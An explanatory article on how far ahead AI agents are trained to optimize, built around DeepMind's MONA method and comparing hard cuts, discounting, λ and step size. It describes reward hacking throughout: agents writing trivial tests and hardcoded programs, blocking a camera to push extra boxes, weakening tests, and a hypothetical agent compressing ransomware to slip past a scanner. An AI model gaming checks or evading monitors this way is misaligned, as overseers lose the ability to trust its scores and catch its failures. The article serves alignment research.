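# How far ahead should an AI agent be trained to optimize? The horizon between myopic and outcome-based training

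## What is the optimization horizon, and why would anyone shorten it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and gets numerical scores for them, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The optimization horizon is the number of steps whose scores affect how strongly the algorithm reinforces an action. If the horizon is one step, only the score for that action counts, and researchers call this myopic training. If it covers the whole task, the scores for all later steps count too, including the score for a final result that arrives hundreds of steps later.

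Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a long horizon because many useful actions bring their benefits late. The case for shortening it comes from AI safety. When late rewards reinforce early actions, an agent can learn to use the early part of a task to set up high scores later, in ways its designers did not intend and may not notice. With a short horizon, training no longer rewards this behavior, but it also doesn't reward good long-term plans unless someone recognizes in advance that they are good.

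### An agent that writes tests, then code

A coding exercise from *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), can serve as an example. The agent, a language model, gets a small programming problem in plain English, such as deciding from three side lengths whether a triangle is isosceles. It first writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output, and then writes the program. Another language model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, ignoring whether they cover the difficult cases. The program is also scored from 0 to 1, depending on how many of the agent's own tests it passes.

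Writing the tests is one step and writing the program is another. A step is a unit of agent output that ends with a reward or with a response from the environment, which the agent can then react to. The state is the information the agent has at a given step (at the second step, the problem and the tests). The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, which here is the language model itself. The reward is the score for a step. An episode is one run from problem to finished program, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

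Designers sometimes give later rewards less weight in that sum. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the return from step $i$ to the last step $T$ is

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i}\, r_T .$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. With γ = 0, only the present reward counts. With γ = 1, delay makes no difference. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that nearly all training of language models uses γ = 1.

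The value function gives the expected return from any state onward if the agent keeps following its policy. In the coding exercise, the state after a set of very easy tests has a high value because almost any program will pass them, which gives an agent that maximizes return a reason to favor easy tests.

### Reward hacking, in one step or several

A reward is a stand-in, usually an imperfect one, for what the designer wants. Yang and colleagues retell a classic case in which an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, picking up the same items over and over, and never finished the race.

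Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a narrower definition: behavior that raises the proxy reward (the score in use) while lowering the true reward (what that score is meant to measure). The narrower definition suits experiments, where researchers can hold back a trustworthy measure, such as a set of good tests that the agent never sees. The broader one also covers cases where nobody has such a measure, which are the cases that worry Farquhar and colleagues.

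The team then distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In a single-step hack, the agent takes one undesired action and gets a high reward for it. The coding agent can do this at its second step by writing a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer from a list. Another example is a chatbot that flatters its user to get a better rating. In a multi-step hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are needed for the high return, and none of these is enough alone. The coding agent does this by writing tests that are correct but trivial, then a sloppy program that passes them. Sloppy code would fail a thorough set of tests, and trivial tests earn only the test-writing score until a program passes them.

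In a blog post on the paper, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah justify focusing on multi-step hacks by assuming that people can evaluate single actions more easily than long sequences, and that single-step hacks typically do less harm. A single action leaves fewer ways to tamper with a sensor or undermine an evaluation. Over many steps, an agent can also steer into situations unlike any that people have experienced, where human judgement is least reliable. Both assumptions depend on steps being small. A single "step" in which an agent writes and launches an entire software system would be about as hard to judge as any sequence, so Farquhar and colleagues make the designer responsible for keeping steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

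The usual remedy for reward hacking is to patch the reward so that the bad behavior no longer scores well. This works as long as someone notices the behavior. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that trains to make money with a computer and discovers ransomware. A basic scanner catches the malicious code on its way out. If the designers then penalize the agent for setting off the scanner and continue with ordinary reinforcement learning, a capable agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, and the patch would have made the behavior harder to find. Shortening the horizon is meant for this kind of case, since it doesn't require the overseer (the person or model that scores the agent's steps) to recognize the hack.

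### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

"Horizon" can refer to any of at least four lengths that matter for an agent trained this way. Suppose the coding agent, whose training is myopic, now has to build a program out of five functions, writing tests and then code for each, which makes ten steps.

| Length | What it measures | In the example | A way to change it alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
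| Task length | Steps from start to finish | 10 | Ask for ten functions, which takes 20 steps |
| Step size | How much the agent does in one step | One short file | Ask for five harder functions, so that each file runs to hundreds of lines |
| Optimization horizon (M) | Steps, counting the current one, whose rewards count when training reinforces an action | 1 | Set M = 10, so that the score of the last function also reinforces the first set of tests |
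| Planning horizon | How far ahead the agent itself reasons when it acts | The function at hand | Prompt the agent to sketch the whole program before it writes anything |

In practice, some of these change together. If a designer divides a job into smaller steps, the job takes more steps and a one-step horizon covers less of it.

What counts as a step is also a choice. Yang and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action, while *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a system for training agents, counts everything the model writes in one call as a single action. This choice can determine whether a training run is described as myopic or full-horizon. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats a chatbot that writes one answer and gets one score for it as facing a decision problem with a single step, so a horizon of M = 1 covers the whole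 episode. Counted in tokens, the same answer is an episode of perhaps a thousand steps with one reward at the end, so the training has a full horizon even though the algorithm is the same. A claim that some training is "myopic" therefore means little unless we know what counts as a step. For safety, the natural step is one that an overseer can judge.

The evaluation organization METR publishes a well-known measure related to task length, the "time horizon" of an AI model. As Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, this is the time people need for software tasks on which the AI has an even chance of success. It describes how hard a task the model can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects, in its list of common questions, the misreading that it describes how long the model can work unattended. You also can't tell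 from it which optimization horizon the developers used.

The optimization horizon and the planning horizon are the two terms most often confused. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up to the DeepMind work, describes myopic optimization as restricting the agent to "a short planning horizon", but the designer actually sets how far back rewards travel during training. An agent trained with M = 1 may still plan far ahead, because the overseer can reward steps that look useful for a distant goal, and reasoning about that goal is a good way to find such steps. A language model also learns habits of planning from text written by people who plan, and later training with a short optimization horizon may not remove them.

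There is some direct evidence for such habits, on a small scale. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, which looks short-sighted, but Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found signs of planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Altering a model's internal activity at the end of a couplet's first line changed both the rhyme at the end of the second line and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found more limited evidence in the Qwen-3 family of open models. Simple planning, such as choosing "an" because the word "accountant" is coming, grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing couplets. Planning a line of verse is also much simpler than planning a multi-step scheme, but these results show that short-sighted training can leave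 a model with some foresight.

### The two ends of the scale

At the long end, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that picks, in each state $s_i$, the action $a$ with the highest sum of present reward and future value:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\Big( r(s_i,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s_{i+1})\big] \Big).$$

Here π is the policy, $v$ is the value function, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that might come next. "Argmax" means the action that makes the expression in brackets largest. The value term accounts for all reward from the rest of the episode.

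Purely myopic training deletes that term and keeps $r(s_i,a)$. This is equivalent to setting γ = 0. Such an agent does whatever scores best right now, which is enough for some jobs and hopeless for others. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", puts something else in the empty place:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{a}\Big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \Big).$$

The term $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward, the ordinary score for the step. $r^A$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action led to. In practice, a single score may contain both.

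Some invented numbers show the difference. Let the coding agent choose between trivial and thorough tests, both of which earn 0.9 for validity. Its program will then score 1.0 on the trivial tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones, and γ is 1. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the choice of trivial tests is worth 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 and the choice of thorough tests 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so training pushes toward trivial tests. Under purely myopic training the two tie at 0.9 and there is no push in either direction. Now add an overseer who reads the tests and grants approval of 0.2 to the trivial set and 0.7 to the thorough one, on the grounds that thorough tests are more likely to lead to a working program. Under MONA the totals are 1.1 and 1.6, and training pushes toward thorough tests. (When Farquhar and colleagues ran the real exercise, ordinary training produced the trivial-tests hack and MONA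 avoided it, even though their overseer ignored coverage.)

The program that looks up its answers in a list requires only the second step, so it earns reward at every horizon unless the score for that step penalizes it.

Scoring every step is also different from shortening the horizon, although people often conflate the two. Developers can score each step and then train on the sum of the scores over the whole episode. The agent then learns to take steps that each look good and together earn a high total, so it can still learn a hack whose individual steps look fine. In the DeepMind comparison, both kinds of training used the same step scores and differed only in how far back later scores could reinforce earlier steps.

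### Where foresight comes from

Future value and approval occupy the same position in the two equations, and both are estimates of what lies ahead, but they come from different sources. The value function reflects the rewards that the agent went on to collect in earlier episodes. It goes up after trivial tests because those tests led to high scores, so training can pick up the trick even if nobody has thought of it. Approval reflects what an overseer expects, so it goes up only for actions whose usefulness the overseer can see.

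Farquhar and colleagues call these "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". Reinforcement learning normally gets most of its power from foresight through optimization. During training, the algorithm does a kind of planning by working backward from later rewards to the actions that made them possible. Foresight through reward happens when the person or model giving the score takes future usefulness into account. The blog post points out that people do this implicitly all the time, although by the textbook a reward shouldn't include future usefulness. They do it because the algorithm then doesn't have to work out which early action deserved the credit. In MONA, all of the agent's trained foresight should come through the reward rather than optimization.

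The argument is that this makes the agent more predictable, because training gives it no incentive to learn a strategy that makes no sense to its overseer. The agent can still go beyond what a person would have done. It may work at a speed and scale that no person could match, or propose an unfamiliar approach and explain why it would work, which the overseer can approve if the explanation is convincing. But a persuasive explanation of a bad idea can also win approval, and the MONA paper acknowledges that letting the agent argue for its actions can make single-step hacking more likely.

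### What a short horizon gives up

A long horizon can find plans that nobody foresaw, both good and bad.

The standard example of a good one is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. Yang and colleagues credit the move to a sparse reward, which left the program free to work out how to play. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because an overseer asked to approve it in advance would probably have refused.

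But the reward in Go is perfectly specified, so a strategy that wins is a good one even if it baffles people. When the reward is only a proxy for what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score could mean that the agent has found something people had missed, or that it has reached a situation where the score no longer tracks what they want. The MONA paper argues that people can't in general be relied on to tell these apart, or even to notice that they need to. If that is right, giving up the discoveries to avoid the failures may make sense for a very capable agent with a vague goal, though it wouldn't for a Go program.

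Shortening the horizon also takes more human work. With a long horizon, the designer only has to recognize a good result, and the algorithm works out which actions produced it. With M = 1, someone has to judge in advance how useful each step will be. A MONA agent will also usually look worse on the measured reward, almost by definition, because it isn't maximizing the total. Whether it is really worse depends on how far that reward can be trusted, which is in doubt.

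### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Farquhar and colleagues draw on the idea of approval-directed agents, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put forward in 2014. Most AI safety researchers at the time assumed that a machine would pursue a goal, and asked how to give it the right one. Christiano instead proposed an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Such an agent doesn't need a final goal that is right from the start, and the overseer can correct course as new situations come up.

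Practical work on training from human feedback commonly used a similar kind of approval before anyone treated it as a safety measure. The MONA paper cites research from 2012 that optimized human feedback myopically, and a 2017 finding that such feedback often already contains foresight, because people who score an agent's behavior tend to reward what they think will help later.

In 2020 Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, argued against myopic training, and the MONA team takes one worry from that discussion seriously. An agent might reason, at a single step, about its own goals and future, and choose an action that commits its later selves to a course it has set. Training with M = 1 doesn't reward this, but it might still produce an agent that does it. Farquhar and colleagues say their method comes with no guarantees.

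The 2025 paper added a formal objective, a rule against basing approval on observed consequences, and experiments comparing the resulting method, MONA, with ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training the systems of the time with MONA, because the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could still hope to catch reward hacking and patch it. They advised more monitoring first. They expected this advice to change once important reward hacks were likely to go undetected or be hard to patch, especially if models looked capable of copying themselves. They also allowed for using MONA earlier if a developer could not tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and did not trust the monitor to catch them all.

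## In what ways can the horizon be shortened, and how do they differ?

A designer can shorten the optimization horizon by ignoring all rewards after a fixed number of steps, or by giving later rewards less weight. Both change the objective, the quantity that training is meant to maximize. Many training algorithms have a setting called λ that looks similar but only affects how the algorithm estimates that quantity. The designer can also keep the number of steps fixed and change how much the agent does in each one.

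We can compare them using an example adapted from an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, with invented step counts. An agent in a small grid world earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The honest route earns 1 point at step 4, which ends the episode. The hack is to block the camera with a box and then push two boxes into the hole, earning 1 point at step 7 and another at step 11. The agent picks a route at step 1 and can't switch. It also loses 0.01 points per step, as in the original experiment. Over a whole episode, the honest route earns 0.96 points and the hack earns 1.89, so ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 1 favors the hack.

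### Ignoring rewards after M steps

With a hard cut, training credits an action with M rewards, counting its own, and with nothing after that. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, call this sum a fixed-horizon return:

$$G_i^{(M)} = r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{M-1} r_{i+M-1}.$$

Farquhar and colleagues add the overseer's approval at the end of this window, which gives a range of objectives between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning:

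$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\Big].$$

The indices here differ from the printed ones. In the main text of the MONA paper, the sum runs from $i$ to $i+M$, which makes M + 1 rewards, and approval comes one step later still. But the appendix treats M = 1 as MONA itself, with a single reward. The formula above follows the appendix, so M counts the current step, and setting M = 1 gives back the MONA objective. (The appendix also describes adding approval to the reward before running the M-step calculation, so that every step in the window carries approval. At M = 1 this makes no difference.)

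In the grid world, leaving approval aside, the result depends on which rewards fall inside the window at step 1. If M is 3 or less, both routes have only incurred step penalties, and training gives the agent no reason to prefer one. If M is 4, 5 or 6, only the honest route's reward counts. From 7 to 10, each route has one reward in the window, and the honest route scores slightly higher because it stops incurring step penalties sooner. At M = 11, the second box's reward also falls inside the window, and the hack scores higher.

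The hard cut described here differs from the "n-step" methods common in reinforcement learning. Both stop adding up rewards after n steps, but n-step methods then add a value estimate for everything that follows, while the hard cut adds only approval. Because n-step methods estimate the full return, a reward far beyond step n can still reinforce an early action through the value estimate. A value estimate at the end of the window can also be a deliberate part of the objective, in which case it is called a terminal value.

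A fixed-length window also has a defect, because it moves forward with the agent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a prize whenever it likes. The prize is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the step after that, and so on. An agent with a two-step window prefers at every step to wait one more, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 waits twice and takes the 3/4, because after that the prize grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it.

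Lattimore and Hutter call such an agent time-inconsistent because it makes a plan and then abandons it without having learned anything new. They extend a 1955 result by Strotz, which implies that among schemes that weight a reward only by how far away it is, only ordinary discounting with a constant γ always avoids this. A fixed end date avoids it too, since the end gets closer as the agent proceeds. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same flaw as the two-step agent, but Lattimore and Hutter note that it seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because most games don't reward endless waiting. It might cause more trouble in a task where the agent can always polish its work a little more.

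### Giving later rewards less weight

Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, so the horizon has no exact end. The usual rule of thumb puts it at 1/(1−γ) steps, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to that number. With γ = 0.9, this is 10 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that contain all but a small share ε of the total weight. For ordinary discounting, this is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$, rounded up. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1%, it is 44 steps, more than four times the rule of thumb. Rewards after step 44 still have some weight.

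That remaining weight matters in the grid world. Seen from step 1, a reward at step $k$ has weight $\gamma^{k-1}$. If we leave out the small step cost, the honest route is worth γ³ and the hack γ⁶ + γ¹⁰. Dividing both by γ³ shows that the hack wins when

$$\gamma^3 + \gamma^7 > 1,$$

which happens above about γ = 0.863. The rule-of-thumb horizon at that point is about 7 steps, although the hack needs 11 to pay in full.

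If the second box is instead worth 10 points, the condition becomes γ³ + 10γ⁷ > 1, and the threshold falls to about 0.68. At that γ, the rule of thumb gives a horizon of about 3 steps, too short to reach even the honest payoff, yet the reward at step 11 determines whether the hack wins. If the second box is worth 1,000 points, the threshold is about 0.37. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the hack wins if the second box is worth more than (1 − γ³)/γ⁷.

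| Setting | Honest route | Hack, second box worth 1 | Hack, second box worth 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard cut, M = 3 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Hard cut, M = 6 | 0.96 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Hard cut, M = 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hard cut, M = 11 | 0.96 | 1.89 | 10.89 |
| Discount, γ = 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Discount, γ = 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 1.34 |
| Discount, γ = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 4.02 |

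(The hard-cut rows use γ = 1 and include the step cost. The discount rows leave it out.)

A large enough reward can outweigh any discount factor above zero, but it can't overcome a hard cut that comes before it. This is a strong reason to prefer the hard cut as a safety measure, because the designer doesn't have to guess how much reward an unknown hack might produce, though they still have to guess how long the hack would take.

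A cap on rewards makes discounting safer. If the reward at each step is at most 1, a hack that first yields reward at step 7 is worth at most γ⁶ + γ⁷ + …, or γ⁶/(1−γ), even if it yields reward at every step after that. The honest route is worth more than this whenever γ is below about 0.68. Discounting is therefore least safe where a single reward can be huge, as for an agent whose reward is the money it makes.

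Lowering γ also doesn't move an agent steadily from long-term to short-term behavior. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small example of a fork where one branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The discounted value of this branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is close to zero when γ is near 0 or 1 and highest in between. The agent takes this branch at intermediate values of γ and the other branch at very low and very high values.

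Researchers usually lower γ to make learning easier, not for safety. The effect of one action on a distant reward is hard to separate from the effects of other actions, and discounting removes some of that noise. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularization term, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting limited data too closely. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the discounted update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted objective.

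In practice, γ changes what the agent learns to do, and more data or better value predictions won't undo this. But the usual code doesn't quite maximize the discounted return. The exact gradient of that return (the direction of change that increases it fastest) multiplies the update for step $t$, counting from zero, by a further $\gamma^t$, so late steps count for less in training. Popular algorithms omit this factor. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that for every γ below 1, there are tasks in which the resulting update isn't the gradient of any function. This is because the update ignores how the policy affects which states come up later.

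Omitting the extra factor helps myopic training. If it were kept with γ = 0, the agent would learn only from the first action of each episode. Without it, the agent learns from every action's immediate reward, and no action gets credit for leading to states where later rewards are high.

It can still go badly when one policy has to choose actions in many states. In an example by Nota and Thomas with γ = 0, a single parameter sets the probability of choosing action 1 over action 2 in every state. Choosing action 1 throughout earns 1, then −2, then 100. Choosing action 2 throughout earns −1, then 2, then −100. Training compares only immediate rewards, and action 2's advantage at the second step is twice action 1's advantage at the first, so the agent ends up choosing action 2 every time. Its total is −99, the lowest possible. An overseer who knew about the last reward could prevent this by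 approving of action 1 at the second step.

### The λ setting

Many algorithms don't reinforce an action according to its raw return. They use its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would get on average from the same state. A learned value function $V$ supplies the comparison. At each step, the algorithm computes an error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

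which is positive if the reward and the new prediction together exceed the old prediction. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up these errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ ranges from 0, where only the current error counts, to 1, where the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus $V(s_t)$. Raising λ makes the estimate noisier but less reliant on the predictions.

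The factor γλ discounts later prediction errors, not later rewards. Errors more than about 1/(1−γλ) steps ahead count for little, which is 20 steps when γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. An action can still get immediate credit for a reward further away than that if the value function is accurate, because the predicted value rises as soon as the agent does something that leads to reward later.

The grid world shows this when γ = 1, there is no step cost and the agent picks each route half the time. An accurate value function then predicts 1.5 at the start, 1 after the first step of the honest route and 2 after the first step of the hack. Even with λ = 0, seemingly the most short-sighted setting, the advantage is +0.5 for the first step of the hack and −0.5 for the first honest step. These advantages are the same with λ = 1, so training reinforces the hack from its first step in both cases.

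Now suppose the value function is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere. The errors are then just the rewards, and λ acts exactly like a discount factor. With λ = 0.8, the honest route scores 0.51 and the hack scores 0.37, as in the table. This protection against the hack fades as the value function learns, so λ isn't a reliable way to make training myopic.

According to Schulman and colleagues, lowering γ biases the update even when the value function is accurate, while lowering λ biases it only when the value function is inaccurate. They also found that the best λ is much lower than the best γ. For a simulated two-legged walker, for example, γ worked best between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99.

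The value function was poor in one experiment with a language model. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason at length about competition mathematics, with one reward at the end. They report that developers commonly use γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 in such training. With these settings, the final reward has a weight of about 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier and almost none for a token 1,000 places earlier. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell.

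Yuan and colleagues fixed this by pretraining the value function and using λ = 1 for its updates, while keeping a lower λ for the policy's updates. The score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. A policy with a low λ can therefore still learn from a very distant reward if the value function can pass information about that reward back to earlier steps. *TPPO* (2026) avoids the decay by setting both γ and λ to 1 in its main experiments.

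### Larger and smaller steps

Farquhar and colleagues point out that choosing the step size is closely related to choosing the horizon. In the grid world, suppose the designer treats four moves as one step and keeps M = 1. The reward for the honest route arrives at move 4, within the first step. The rewards for the hack arrive in the second and third steps, outside the window, so training favors the honest route. If the designer instead treats 11 moves as one step, the whole hack becomes a single-step hack and falls inside the M = 1 window.

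An experiment that Farquhar and colleagues tried and left out of their main results used this kind of choice. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Myopic optimization meant that they learned from one auction at a time, however many rounds of bidding it took. As the team had expected, they settled into starting low and bidding up to their limits. (The comparison was inconclusive, because agents with ordinary training didn't settle into the collusion that the team had predicted for them.)

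For language models, a step is usually either a token or a turn (everything the model writes before the environment responds). If each turn is a step, a task with a single answer has only one step, so γ has no later rewards to discount. *SeeUPO* (2026) calls this case a contextual bandit. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues for using turns because the state grows by one token at a time within an answer but by a whole block of environment text between answers, which makes a token-by-token value function harder to learn.

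The same γ therefore reaches very different distances depending on the size of a step. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats each training episode both as a series of turns, with γ and λ set to 0.95, and as a series of tokens, with both set to 1. By the rule of thumb, γ = 0.95 reaches about 20 turns. If it were applied to tokens, it would reach only about 20 of them, or perhaps one sentence. In *VETTA*, the turn-level estimate sets the average credit for a whole answer, and the token-level estimate only shifts credit between the tokens within it.

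Larger steps and a longer hard cut have different effects, even when they cover the same number of moves. With M = 4 and steps of one move, every move gets credit for its own reward and the next three. With M = 1 and steps of four moves, the fourth move gets no credit for anything in the next step. Because the end of the step is fixed, like the end date in Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can't gain by putting off a reward past it, but the overseer has to judge four moves at once.

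### Later actions are learning too

When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the horizon can still affect the objective indirectly despite a hard cut, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The rewards inside an action's window depend on what the agent does in the following steps, and those later actions are trained using windows that reach further ahead.

Suppose M = 3, γ = 1 and the agent uses one policy for all steps. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 0.5 and stop, or continue. Step 2 gives no reward. At step 3, the agent chooses between a patient option, which gives a reward of 1 at step 4, and a scheme, which gives 0.9 immediately and a further X at step 5.

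If X is 0, training at step 3 favors the patient option, because 1 is more than 0.9. The window for step 1 ends at step 3, before that option pays, so continuing looks worthless at step 1 and the agent learns to take the 0.5. If X is 5, training at step 3 favors the scheme, which pays 0.9 within the window for step 1, so the agent learns to continue. The reward at step 5 has changed the choice at step 1, although it lies two steps outside the window. With other numbers, a distant reward can lead the agent to avoid a route instead.

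This can't happen with M = 1, since the window contains no later actions. It also can't happen if the agent has a separate policy for each number of steps remaining. At step 3, the agent would then have only one step left in the window, so it would take the 0.9 whatever X was. De Asis and colleagues describe methods that learn this way, and note that what the agent learns for longer horizons doesn't affect the best policy for a shorter one. These methods need an extra value function for each step of the horizon, although the value functions can share most of a network.

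Farquhar and colleagues used a method of this kind, value iteration, in their grid-world experiments at intermediate horizons. It works backward from the end of the window. Their neural-network experiments compared only M = 1 with the full horizon. Their results for intermediate M therefore don't measure the indirect effect. The researchers expect this effect to be hard to predict but probably more benign than optimizing the full return directly.

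## How far ahead does the training of today's language models look?

The training horizon is usually longer for agents than for chatbots. When developers train a chatbot on ratings of single replies, nothing that happens after the reply affects the score. When they train an agent on whole tasks, they usually credit the final result to every step. Researchers have also built many schemes that score each turn separately, but most of these derive the scores from how the task ended, so late results still affect how early steps are scored.

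### Single replies and the bandit problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned language models into usable assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers had people write examples of good answers, then trained a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then answered more prompts, and training reinforced the answers that the reward model scored highly.

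Reward models usually assume a simple link between scores and preferences, called the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(c,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $c$, the chance that a person prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,y) - r(c,y')\big),$$

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

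Training a model on these scores is a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, which are nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler picks a machine, pulls the lever once and gets a payout, and the pull doesn't change what the machines will pay next time. In RLHF, the whole response is the pull and its score is the payout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats a response as one action with one reward, and notes that this means the model doesn't need to explore how its environment behaves. Since each episode has only one step, M = 1 covers the whole episode.

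Conversations have many turns, but RLHF on single replies scores each reply separately. The third reply in a ten-turn conversation gets a score for how good it looks given what came before, and whatever the user writes next doesn't affect that score.

The MONA team places RLHF on single replies at roughly the fully myopic end of its scale. The team thinks this training avoids multi-step reward hacking and is safer than training on final outcomes. Unlike this kind of RLHF, MONA also lets the agent optimize rewards from an environment over a limited number of steps.

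Other researchers see the same short horizon as a defect. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a chatbot that doesn't have enough information to answer well and can either answer anyway or ask the user for details. A rater who sees only that turn can hardly tell which is better, because that depends on what the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply. They also mention a seller who asks for too high a price, which looks like a mistake unless you know it is the opening of a negotiation.

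Their solution is to collect preferences between whole conversations. For each reply, their algorithm estimates the probability that the finished conversation will win such a comparison if the model continues with its current policy, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. This value covers the full horizon with no discount. They tested the approach on a language model that played a teacher guiding a student through a topic, and the multi-turn methods significantly outperformed single-turn ones.

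Farquhar and colleagues cite this paper as an example of the longer horizons they expect will make reward hacking more sophisticated. Shani and colleagues want raters to see what an action led to, because raters judge badly without that information, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want to withhold it, because an agent can learn to produce outcomes that look good. Which approach is better depends largely on how well an overseer can judge a clarifying question before the user has answered it.

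### One score for a whole task

Agents that use tools usually train on tasks with many turns. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical set-up. At each turn, the model reads the question and the history so far, writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a search engine. The tool's output becomes part of the history for the next turn. The model gets a reward only on the last turn, when it gives its answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

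The most common way of learning from such a reward is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. It needs no value function. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts. If attempt $i$ gets reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

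where $G$ is the number of attempts and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose an agent tries to fix a software bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. GRPO gives each attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote during it. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training skips only the text that came from the environment. In a successful attempt, the command that opened an irrelevant file therefore gets the same +1.73 as the line that fixed the bug.

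Some versions compute the mean differently. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes one that copies each attempt's reward to all its turns before averaging, so attempts with more turns count more toward the mean. The tokens within an attempt still share one advantage.

With a single reward $R$ at the last turn $T$ and a discount factor γ, the discounted return from turn $i$ is $\gamma^{T-i}R$. If γ were 0.95, the first turn of a 50-turn task would get about 8% as much credit as the last. GRPO gives both turns the same credit, so γ must be 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation don't change this, because they affect all turns of an attempt equally. GRPO with a final reward is therefore ordinary full-horizon reinforcement learning, with M equal to the length of the episode.

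Training can therefore reinforce a reward hack that happens long before the reward. If an agent weakens a test at turn 3 and its code passes as a result at turn 40, training reinforces the sabotage as strongly as the final submission.

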